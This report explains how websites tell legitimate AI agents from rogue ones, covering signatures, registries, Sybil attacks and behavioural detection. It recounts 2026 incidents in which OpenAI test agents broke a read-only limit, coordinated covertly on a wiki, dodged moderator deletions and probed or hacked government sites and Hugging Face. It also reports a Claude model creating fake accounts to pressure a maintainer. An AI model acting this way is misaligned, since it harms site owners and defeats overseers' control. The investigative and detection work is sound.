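# Telling legitimate AI agents from rogue ones online: identifiers, signatures, registries and detection

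## What a website can see of an AI agent, and what makes an agent rogue

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal with little supervision. People use agents on the web to plan trips, order food and compare prices, and companies use them for work such as automated testing. An agent acts for a user, which may be a person or an organisation, and normally has an operator, the company or person that runs it and can stop it. Here, "site" means the website or online service that an agent contacts. A rogue agent acts outside what its operator, its user or the law allows, or has no operator who takes responsibility for it.

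Site owners want to keep rogue agents out and let useful ones in. Lee and Elmore work at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for websites. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, they write that web security's old rule of thumb, that bots are bad and humans are good, no longer holds. People commit fraud, and site owners want some bots because otherwise nobody would find their pages. A single visit can even involve both a human and a bot, as when a shopper browses an online store and leaves the checkout to an automated assistant.

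Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (September 2026) reports that automated visitors account for more than half of the traffic reaching sites on the company's network, with AI agents as the fastest-growing part. The figure covers all automation. Cloudflare Radar's public statistics page, *Bot Traffic Worldwide*, defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, so a search crawler counts the same as an AI agent making a purchase.

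The bot share also depends on which requests are counted. After Cloudflare's second-quarter results, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that bots made 60.5% of requests for HTML, the pages themselves. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data, reports that bots made only 35.49% of all web requests in the third quarter. The figures probably differ because a person's browser also fetches a page's images, scripts and fonts, while many crawlers fetch only the page. How traffic is labelled affects the share too. On 24 September the bot share jumped by about two points, on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated.

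AI agents in the strict sense, those that drive a real browser for a user, seem to account for a small part of bot activity so far. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, attributes 22.8% of bot activity to search engine crawlers, 19.7% to search-engine optimisation tools and 3.8% to assistants that fetch a page to answer a user's question. Browser-driving agents are not among its fifteen busiest types, the last of which accounts for 0.2%. But Fortune (2026) reports, citing the security firm HUMAN Security, that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose 7,851% in one year. A percentage that large implies a tiny starting point, and any such count is probably too low, since an agent in an ordinary browser can pass for a person.

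### One request, from the user to the shop

Suppose a user tells an agent to find a kettle for under £40 and order it. The instruction goes to the operator's servers. There the model turns it into steps and controls a browser, also on the operator's machines, which opens the shop's page. What arrives at the shop is a short block of text, roughly like this:

```
GET /kettles?max_price=40 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
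User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) Chrome/148.0.0.0 ExampleAgent/1.0
```

The shop's server also has the network address (IP address) the connection came from, which it needs to send a reply. It receives little else. The user's instruction stays with the operator, as do the user's name, device and location unless the agent logs in to the user's account at the shop.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats an AI agent as an intermediary that hides the user from the site, as VPNs have done for years by relaying a person's traffic through their own addresses. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the company thinks site owners can no longer block intermediaries and ask visitors to switch them off, because this is impractical once most visitors arrive through one. The site meanwhile bears the cost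 when a customer disputes an order, someone abuses a password or an agent reads an article without anyone seeing the advertisements.

An agent that runs on the user's own computer, such as OpenClaw, sends requests from the user's home IP address, possibly through their everyday browser. The shop may be unable to tell that no person is at the keyboard.

A web client names its own software in the user-agent string, the third line of the sample above, but anyone can write anything there. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that the string also serves two conflicting purposes. An agent built on Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even if its operator wants the site to recognise it as an agent. In June 2026, by TechnologyChecker's figures, 78.6% of bot traffic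 claimed to be Chrome, against 68.3% of human traffic. Some of those bots really do run Chrome, but the claim is useless for telling bots from people.

An IP address is harder to fake, because replies to a false address never reach the sender, but many parties share the same address. An operator who rents cloud machines uses the cloud company's addresses. Meunier and Major describe how the cloud company publishes these addresses as its own and the operator then publishes them again, with little to link the second list to whoever rents the machines. Buying dedicated addresses takes money, time and specialist knowledge, and the addresses may carry a bad reputation from an earlier holder. Thousands of users can also share one operator's address, so a shop that blocks it because of one abusive customer blocks the others too.

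Site owners can publish their wishes in robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed place on the site that lists which bots may fetch which pages. A bot's operator decides whether it complies, and a bot that ignores the file still gets the page unless the owner has set up the server to refuse. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, class robots.txt among voluntary standards and call Cloudflare's network-level blocking far more effective, which is fair, though Cloudflare sells the blocking. Known Agents finds that bots follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time on the websites it covers, but it reports compliance agent by agent, and a scraper that poses as a person's Chrome browser is hard to count that way. Actual refusals are becoming common. TechnologyChecker reports that 37.26% of crawler requests ended in a 400-series error code in the third quarter of 2026, up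 from 14.39% a year before, though those codes cover missing pages as well as refusals.

### What a signature proves

An operator could agree on a secret password with every site its agents visit, but Meunier and Major consider this impractical beyond a few partners, and each additional site that holds the password could leak it. A digital signature avoids sharing a secret. The operator generates a pair of long numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. A signing procedure combines the private key with a message to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature against the message, and the check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computation. An agent signs part of its web request, and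 Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, specifies how.

According to Meunier and Major, a successful signature check shows that someone who holds the key signed the request. It does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised what it is doing.

Authentication is proof that a party holds the identity it claims, which a signature can provide. Authorisation is permission to do a particular thing. A shop can be certain that a request comes from ExampleAgent and still not want ExampleAgent in its checkout, and a user who asked for the price of a kettle may never have agreed to buy one. Attribution is finding out afterwards who ran an agent, as outsiders did in 2026 when they traced agents to OpenAI.

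An AI agent's actions have to be attributed to a person or a company, because agents are not legal entities and courts cannot fine them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this link identity binding and split it into two steps, authenticating an identity and then tying that identity to the agent or its actions. They compare it to a licence plate, which, together with a registry, connects a car to a driver. Some online services can trace an action only to a pseudonymous account. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible. Chan and colleagues note that blame might also be shared among the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its actions and the company that employs them.

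### Four kinds of unwanted agent

An impostor uses a known bot's name. It might send the user-agent string of Googlebot, Google's search crawler, because few sites block Google. Signatures work well against impostors if the site owner knows that the genuine bot always signs. Otherwise, an unsigned copy still looks plausible. Impostors also harm the company they imitate, whose real crawler may end up on a blocklist.

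A different conflict arises when the user sent the agent and the site forbids it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* notes that bots now take direction from individual users as well as from their owners, often for purposes that site owners like, such as making a purchase. Publishers have more reason to object, since a user who reads an agent's summary of an article doesn't see the ads on the page. Cloudflare's customers can now block some agents only on the pages that carry ads, Rijo reports, and many sites could use this option, since Weiss and colleagues say that more than 20% of the web sits behind the company's network. Such an agent may identify itself truthfully, but doing so may let the site block it, which gives the operator a motive to hide. Whether the agent is rogue as well as unwanted depends on whether the law puts the site's refusal above the user's instruction, a question behind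 Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity.

Sometimes an agent exceeds what its own operator allowed. For example, a company might set an agent to test its software, and the agent might go on to post on a stranger's website. The requests come from the company's real addresses and, if the company signs its traffic, carry genuine signatures, so the agent passes every identity check. The website's owner can recognize the agent as rogue only by its conduct. A verified identity is still useful because the owner can contact the operator, who can switch the agent off.

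The hardest agent to deal with is one that nobody takes responsibility for. Someone started it on a rented machine and forgot about it, or deliberately hid their identity. It may well have a cryptographic key and a stable name. The site owner can block that name but has no one to contact or sue.

Identity and conduct therefore vary separately, and a site owner can meet any of the four combinations.

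| | Acceptable conduct | Unacceptable conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity known** | A search crawler that names itself and keeps to the site's rules | A well-known company's genuine, signed agent that does what neither the company nor the site permits |
| **Identity unknown** | A personal agent in an ordinary browser that compares prices and leaves | An unnamed agent that tries stolen passwords |

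Identification does least to prevent harm in the cell for known identity and unacceptable conduct. A site owner who admits every agent with a verified name admits this one too, perhaps with fewer checks than an unidentified agent would face. Cloudflare's own label also takes conduct into account. Lee and Elmore define a "verified" bot as one that declares itself honestly and does not abuse the trust it has earned, and a bot that abuses it loses the status. That rule is sensible, but someone has to notice the abuse before it applies. An owner who blocks every agent the server cannot identify makes the opposite mistake, shutting out the price-comparing agent with no name and its user, who have done nothing wrong.

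### The Sybil attack

Losing a good reputation or landing on a blocklist hurts only if a new identity is hard or expensive to get. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to defeat a system that treats each of them as separate. Chan and colleagues give the example of an online vote. Ticket sales are also vulnerable: if a seller allows two tickets per identity, an attacker with 500 identities can buy 1,000. If each identity costs *c* to create and its two tickets bring a profit of *p* before that cost, the attacker makes money on every new identity as long as *p* is greater than *c* and tickets remain.

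Signatures do not make it harder to take on a new identity, because a computer can generate a new pair of keys in a fraction of a second at almost no cost. Meunier and Major acknowledge this in their draft, where the identifier is the web address at which an agent publishes its keys. An agent can abandon one address and set up another, and the protocol does not try to prevent that because it is meant to help honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A scheme can therefore be very good at stopping impostors, who need one particular name, but do nothing to stop an attacker who can use any new name.

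A registry could help by raising *c*, for example by charging a fee, taking a deposit or asking for identity documents. The dedicated IP addresses that Meunier and Major find too expensive also raised *c* as a side effect. But honest operators have to pay too, and an identity may be worth less to a student with one home-made agent than to a ticket tout. To deter the tout but not the student, the price must be higher than what an identity is worth to the tout and lower than what it is worth to the student. For some sites, no such price exists.

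## The OpenAI agents of 2026 and how outsiders traced them

The best-documented rogue agents so far belonged to OpenAI. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing in-house posted thousands of messages on other people's websites, probed government servers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hardly any of the affected sites' operators seem to have known that they were dealing with agents, let alone whose agents they were. Independent researchers later worked out most of what happened from public records.

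### March to September 2026

The earliest good evidence comes from urlquery.net, a security service that opens a suspicious link in its own browser and publishes a report of what the page did. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the AI research lab Transluce, trace agents on the service back to 6 March. That day, an agent apparently looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the data directly and, when that failed, tried increasingly elaborate workarounds. Thousands of similar requests followed from mid-April. Bursts of scans in November 2025 also look like agents looking for figures, on theme parks and from the Thai government, but they are cruder, and Cable and colleagues are less sure that the same agents made them.

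In May some agents found DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors reconstructed what followed in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which they published on 4 September with the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. The agents were working through timed sets of web-search questions, usually five to a set. One agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, a break of more than 43 minutes, and then very little time for each later question, so an agent that could get answers from others had a large advantage. OpenAI had meant the agents to read the web without writing on it, but they got round that limit, and on 24 May one of them saved a list of useful links on the wiki.

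A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). On 16 June the volume of posts jumped and the agents began to address each other, asking for answers and pooling results. Three days later, one agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and saved a backup under a title starting with ZZZ so that it would last longer. Visitors from OpenAI's own addresses first looked at the wiki on 21 June. The agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

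The attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, and the wiki researchers believe that a different group of agents carried it out. According to their timeline, which draws on OpenAI's report for these events, agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. A security alert flagged unusual network activity on 27 June, but OpenAI's staff traced it to a test and let the test continue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and stopped the agents from posting them. About 700 agents still attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also hacked a second account (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026).

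OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack on its premises over six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI's own report both appeared on 26 August. Neither explicitly mentioned the wiki. Reuters sources, whom Willison quotes, said that OpenAI's managers knew about the wiki by then and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged one.

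On 5 September, the day after the wiki report came out, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had historically treated misaligned behaviour as a research question to write up in publications, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It also said it was still notifying parties whom its models had affected in less significant ways.

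Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was tracing the agents within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By 9 September, Fortune (2026) had a list of 12 further websites. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), which draws on six independent investigations, reports more than 10 and says the behaviour there did not amount to hacking and was in some respects closer to spam.

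The government cases were more serious. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The same day, Cable and colleagues published their urlquery.net evidence, which includes attempts to break into a site of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) also reported failed attempts against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada, and aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House, three other federal departments and five states.

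### How long it took anyone to notice

| Where | First activity | First known to notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| urlquery.net | 6 March | Cable and colleagues, who published on 23 September | up to 201 days |
| DSEWiki | 24 May | A moderator, on 2 June | 9 days |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Cable and colleagues, who told the department on 25 September | up to 100 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | OpenAI, on 19 July | 10 days |

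The date for Hugging Face comes from Willison. It is roughly consistent with a multistate letter of 4 August from the Iowa Attorney General (2026), which cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the hacking for a week.

The moderator reacted quickly, after nine days, but seems to have taken the posts for ordinary spam. Nobody explained publicly that AI agents had written them until 4 September, 103 days after the first post. OpenAI's staff saw the wiki after 28 days. They had the agents' internal logs and could have told the moderator whose agents these were, but there is no public record that they did.

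Larger intrusions weren't easier to notice. Agents sent the Department of Education's site more than 200,000 requests in one day, and a spokesperson later said the department had observed no impact on its services. A large public data service may well absorb that much traffic without anyone looking at it. A handful of new pages stood out on DSEWiki because people edited it only about twice a year.

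### Finding the agents and naming their operator

Von Arx and colleagues could not see web traffic at large, as a company like Cloudflare can. After the Hugging Face attack, they tried several methods to find out whether other agents had left public traces. The one that worked started from the agents' restrictions. An agent that is only allowed to read the web can leave messages only where that restriction fails, so they asked Kimi K3, an AI model, what kinds of software might let this happen. Its list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis, and they used a script to look into each category. When they asked for examples, the second wiki program Kimi listed was the one DSEWiki appears to run on.

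This way of searching takes little effort, but it finds only agents with that particular restriction, because an agent with full access to the web has no reason to gather on an old wiki. It also helped that the wiki was dormant. Almost every recent edit came from an agent, so the researchers had few human posts to separate out. On a busy forum, where agents might write one post in ten thousand, the same clues would also match many human users.

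The first clue to who ran the agents was the names they used. SiliconANGLE reports that they used more than 3,700, including "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", and Fortune (2026) reports that about half referred to OpenAI. A name on an open wiki is no better as proof than a user-agent string, and the same agents sometimes posed as the site's moderators. A hoax is possible, but it is hard to see why anyone would write thousands of posts about American wage statistics on a wiki that almost nobody read, then wait months for someone to find them.

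A blocklist of names would have achieved little. There were about 18,000 posts, an average of only about five per name. If a moderator had banned a name after its first few posts, the next post would probably have come from a different name anyway.

The second clue was that about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses on Microsoft Azure, a cloud service on which OpenAI runs much of its computing. This fits OpenAI well and rules out a crowd of volunteers posting from home, but any of Azure's many other customers could have run these agents. The remaining edits are no easier to attribute, because some agents posted through the clouds of Amazon and DigitalOcean, or through Tor, a network that hides a visitor's address.

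The strongest evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI is timing. According to SiliconANGLE, addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco appeared in the wiki's records on 21 June and browsed the site the way a person would. The edits stopped on 22 June, after agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited, and that day accounts for 30% of all the activity the researchers attribute to people at the company. An outsider can copy a name and rent a machine on Azure, but only someone who controls the agents can switch them off. The researchers think OpenAI probably intervened, but they say the timing could be a coincidence, since a test might have ended that day. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

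A site owner could easily have recognised visits from OpenAI's own network by their addresses, but those visits were apparently just employees reading. The agents came from rented addresses with no company name attached.

Press accounts of the wiki give different numbers, mostly because they count different things. The figure of about 18,000 covers agent posts on all the sites in the report, including PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org. About 17,000 of those posts were on DSEWiki. Willison's figure of about 13,000 covers only the week after 16 June. All these figures are probably slightly low, because DSEWiki keeps old versions only of edits longer than 64 characters, and a few deleted pages cannot be recovered. The number 17,600, which often appears near these figures, refers to a different event. According to the law firm Steptoe, it is the number of agent actions that Hugging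 Face recovered from its logs. Fortune reported that the agents used the wiki for roughly two months, but the edit history runs from 24 May to 2 July, less than six weeks.

### From the wiki to other sites

After OpenAI's confirmation, other investigators could tie new traffic to the company by tying it to the wiki agents. Cable and colleagues did this for the urlquery.net scans, which targeted many of the same data sources as the wiki posts and used similar methods to reach them. The scans also dropped sharply on the same day as the wiki activity.

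These three similarities deserve different weights. Two companies that test their agents on the same public questions will send them to the same obscure databases, so shared targets are weak evidence about who the operator is. Shared tactics are somewhat stronger evidence, though agents built on similar models may find similar tricks. The common end date is hard to explain unless one party controlled both streams of traffic. However, Cable and colleagues found similar activity on urlquery.net after that date, as late as 16 September, so either OpenAI had not stopped all of its agents or some of the later ones belonged to someone else.

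Cable and colleagues mark events on their timeline as supported by higher or moderate confidence evidence. The urlquery.net data contains three hacking attempts. They link the attempts against the Australian institute and Data USA, a statistics site, to the wiki agents, but not the one against the University of New Mexico's digital library. They also suggest that the agents may have picked up these habits over one or more rounds of training, starting with simple lookups in November and reaching attempted break-ins by May. They write that the evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it.

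Rowan H-J (2026), in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, used a longer chain of evidence to link agents to scans of a site run by the UN's trade and development agency. There were about 16,500 scans between 13 April and 19 June. On 6 June, 40 minutes after one of them, somebody created a page on another wiki that listed the exact URLs scanned. Access logs linked that page and related edits and searches to 54 Azure IP addresses, 45 of which had also edited DSEWiki. The agents had also put labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1" into their pages. The IP overlap is good evidence that the agents that edited DSEWiki wrote the page. It does not directly show that they ran the scans, since urlquery.net publishes its reports and a stranger could have copied the URLs from there. But a stranger would have had to do so within 40 minutes and from the same cloud machines, so Rowan H-J's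 judgement that the agents were "highly likely" to be behind the scans seems fair.

In the Department of Education case, Cable and colleagues worked out what the agents were doing from the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive whose page-saving feature the agents were using to send requests. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag that began with "oai", and 99.6% of these used the settings needed to answer one question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four southern states. The question comes from DeepSearchQA, a set of web-search problems that Google published for testing AI systems, so the visitors were almost certainly AI agents working on a test. The operator's identity is less certain, because anyone can download the questions, and the sender chose the tag, as with the names on the wiki.

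The archive recorded 899 requests to the Library and Archives Canada site on two days in May and June, apparently in search of Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attacks. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, because their only evidence was that the tactics and timing resembled what OpenAI's agents did elsewhere.

None of these methods would work well against an operator who wanted to stay hidden. The agents put "OpenAI" in their names, reused addresses across sites and left their working notes in public. Nobody had told them to conceal who ran them, and they seem to have acted mainly to finish their tasks. Someone running agents for theft or fraud could easily avoid most of these mistakes.

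### What the public records leave open

Public evidence can show that agents tried something more easily than it can show that they failed. A team at Asymmetric Security, a cybersecurity company, investigated the case for 48 hours using only public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents reached pre-production systems, the versions of a site that its developers use for testing before release, including one that belonged to the Australian health institute. Some of the agents' requests to these systems returned data, all of it publicly available as far as the team knows. But the records left by some of the agents' methods are now erased or out of reach, and Majid and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from public information alone whether the agents also accessed sensitive data.

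Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of the hacking attempts on urlquery.net succeeded, and in the US and Canadian data they found no case where agents obtained information that was not already public. These findings are less reassuring than they may first appear because, as the researchers point out, they cannot see private scans on urlquery.net, and the agents may have used other services. Albanese spoke of infiltration, while the outside researchers found only attempts and some public data. This may be a difference in wording, or the Australian government may have seen more in its own logs.

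Those logs would settle much of this. A site's server records what it sent back, which an outside archive often doesn't, but its logs may not show who was asking. When an agent has another service fetch a page, the request arrives from that service's address, and the service's operator knows who asked for it. OpenAI has the agents' instructions and reasoning, which would show whether an agent understood that it was crossing a line. Von Arx and colleagues could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki, and could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

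Unlike outsiders, the METR and Redwood researchers could study the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI decided what they could see and for how long. Their investigation covered 7 to 13 July, after the agents on the wiki had gone quiet. The four people who found the wiki had far less information, but OpenAI didn't restrict where or when they looked, which is probably why they found an episode that the official reports had left out.

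### An agent that invented people

Another test went wrong in July at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, and outsiders would have found this one harder to trace. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic notes in its own assessment that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

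The agents on DSEWiki used thousands of names, but mostly to talk to each other, and many of the names pointed to OpenAI. In this case, the agent used false identities to mislead a person. A maintainer who gets the same request from several accounts will naturally assume that several people agree, so this was a small Sybil attack. A researcher who searched the project's public pages for names like "OpenAIResearcher" would have found nothing. The institute could reconstruct events because it was running the test.

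When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. Steptoe adds that in several of the institute's test runs, most of them with Mythos 5, agents used a public code repository as a shared message board, leaving uninvited notes for later agents much as OpenAI's agents did on the wiki.

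### Where incidents get reported

OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting such behaviour when the wiki story broke. It promised a framework within weeks and said it was working with dozens of government agencies on the question. In the meantime, volunteers and small research groups did much of the reporting. Von Arx and colleagues published their data after removing personal details as far as they could. Cable and colleagues released tens of thousands of queries and asked others to keep looking, which led Rowan H-J to examine the UN site.

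Two public databases of AI incidents also cover the case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* describes the agents as "apparently linked to OpenAI", refers readers to the original investigation, and notes that OpenAI disputes calling the activity hacking. The other database is a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and its summaries are written by AI. It lists the wiki episode twice, with the wrong date each time. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in spring 2024, and its *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has them start in May 2023. Anyone who used the monitor to count rogue-agent incidents by year would count this one twice, both times at least two years too early.

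## Detecting agents by their behaviour

The investigators who traced OpenAI's agents had months of public records, and many of the agents used the company's name. A site owner usually has to judge a client during a single visit, while the client claims to be an ordinary browser. Security companies and a growing number of academic researchers therefore look for traces that a client leaves whether or not its operator wants it recognised.

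### What a site can measure

Before a page loads over an encrypted connection, the client sends a message called the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods and extensions it supports. The list depends on the software, so a short code computed from it (JA4 is a common format) works as a fingerprint of the program. A Python script that copies Chrome's user-agent string still sends Python's Client Hello, and a site can detect the mismatch. This check misses an agent that controls a real copy of Chrome, because the Client Hello is Chrome's own.

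Once a page has loaded, a script on it can read the screen size, time zone, fonts, number of processor cores and many other settings, which together make up a browser fingerprint. Agents that run in an operator's cloud tend to stand out because every copy has much the same set-up. Two independent studies, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) and *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Attempts to disguise a browser can make it easier to detect. For example, the stealth mode of Crawl4AI, an open-source tool for collecting web pages, gives the state of the browser's notification permission as "default", which is not a standard value.

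The same script can record how the visitor points and types. A person moves a mouse along a continuous, slightly curved path. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested produced one pointer position, at the target, immediately before each click. Typing differed from agent to agent. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Skyvern, an open-source agent, inserted all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once and then typed the rest at about one key every 10 milliseconds. People hold keys down for longer, vary their timing far more, and often press the next key before releasing the last. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), a guide for researchers who run studies online, adds backspace use and window switching to these signals, but warns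 that recent models already vary their mouse movements.

The server's own log shows the timing and order of page requests, so a site needs no script to collect them. An agent's requests may come in bursts, with pauses while the model works out the next step, and an agent may go straight to a page that people reach through a menu. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built pages to reveal such differences. On one of them, a button appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, so an agent that pressed it without hovering must have found it in the page's code. A site owner can use the same principle to set a trap, by adding a link or form field that sighted visitors cannot see. Any visitor that follows the link or fills in the field is probably software.

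A platform can look for links between accounts, such as a shared address, payment card, browser fingerprint or turn of phrase. Fifty accounts that share a card and signed up in the same minute are probably a Sybil attack, even if each buys only two tickets. Cloud agents make this evidence less reliable. If ChatGPT Agent looks nearly the same no matter who uses it, a thousand unrelated customers can resemble one machine with a thousand accounts.

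### What CAPTCHAs used to separate

A CAPTCHA is a test that a site sets to decide whether a visitor is human. Early ones showed distorted letters, which people could read but software could not. As image recognition improved, designers moved on to photographs, sound clips and small games. Attackers also paid people small sums to solve the puzzles in bulk, as Fayolle and colleagues describe, so anyone willing to pay could get a bot past a CAPTCHA. Many sites now use versions that often show no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, scores visitors on signals such as cookies and cursor movements.

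As late as May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld*, a set of interactive CAPTCHAs for testing AI models, described these puzzles as easy for people and hard for models. It noted that tests of web agents usually left out pages with CAPTCHAs because agents could not get past them. In January and February 2026, Fayolle and colleagues sent six agents to nine decoy sites, seven with a single type of defence and two with a combination. OpenClaw got past all nine, as did Claude for Chrome running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. A puzzle from the provider Prosopo stopped most of the others, but not always because it was too hard to understand. Claude for Chrome, running on a different model, found the right place to click but failed to click it.

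One of the decoy sites used proof of work, which makes the visitor's computer solve a calculation before the page opens. This takes little computing time for a single visitor, but the time adds up for someone who fetches millions of pages. It kept out simple scripts that cannot run a page's code, but every agent with a real browser got through.

Harder puzzles would not help a site tell legitimate agents from rogue ones. Even a perfect test of humanity would block an agent sent to buy a kettle along with one trying stolen passwords. It would not block agents reliably either, because a user whose agent gets stuck can solve the puzzle and hand the browser back.

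### How well the experiments worked

Fayolle and colleagues also measured how much each kind of evidence contributes. They trained a classifier to name the tool behind 1,370 visits by people, agents and older automation software. It was right 60% of the time from network addresses alone, 45% from the Client Hello, 93% from the browser fingerprint and 99% from everything together. The network evidence was weak mainly because an agent on the user's own computer has the user's address and often the same Client Hello as the user's browser. Cloud agents were easier to spot, although Skyvern and the cloud version of Browser Use, another agent, sent their traffic through other people's home connections and appeared to come from more than 30 networks each. The human visits all came from the researchers' two Linux machines, so the 99% is weak evidence of how accurately the classifier would identify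 visits from the public.

Wang and colleagues used a broader human sample, 56 undergraduates on their own computers. The students and seven agents booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum, all on an invented website. Each agent did 1,000 runs, and the students did 546 in total. The classifier's F1 score combines the share of each agent's sessions it recognised with the share of its labels that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. It scored 0.999 using behaviour alone and 0.82 using browser fingerprints alone. The fingerprint score was lower largely because three of the agents looked identical when they ran on the same Mac.

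That figure fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, using behaviour alone. Adding browser fingerprints brought the score back to between 0.93 and 0.97. Real websites differ far more than three pages by the same designers do, so high scores from a single test site deserve some suspicion.

Wang and colleagues also switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The exception was Manus, which is in Cloudflare's directory of bots and so had probably identified itself.

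In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to distinguish humans from bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a common automation library. Three of the four misclassified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. New detectors, trained with "agent" as a third category, caught every agent session. They still caught every session when the agents replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements, because Playwright does not produce the stream of small pointer and wheel signals that a physical device does.

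Choudhary and colleagues expected agents to be detectable by their pauses while the model computes its next action, but the detectors still caught every agent without the measurements designed to capture those pauses. The detectors were recognising the browser automation tool Playwright, whatever was controlling it. They might well miss an agent that sends its clicks through the computer's operating system, a case the study left out. The human data is another weakness because it came from an existing collection of people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse. Some of the perfect separation between humans and agents may therefore reflect how those sessions were recorded.

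### Agents the detector has never seen

A rogue agent's operator is unlikely to supply training examples. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested detection without them. They ran 14 AI models on Wikipedia and Amazon tasks through the same harness, the software that turns a model's output into clicks and keystrokes. A classifier identified the model from its actions and their timing, with F1 scores from 0.45 in the hardest case to 0.96 in the easiest.

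They then trained the classifier on 13 of the models and tested whether it could flag the fourteenth as unfamiliar. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a random session by the held-out model as less familiar than one by a known model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most held-out models scored only somewhat above 0.6, and the highest score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite had been the easiest to identify when the classifier was trained on it, but when held out it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, meaning the classifier tended to rate it as more familiar than the models in its training data.

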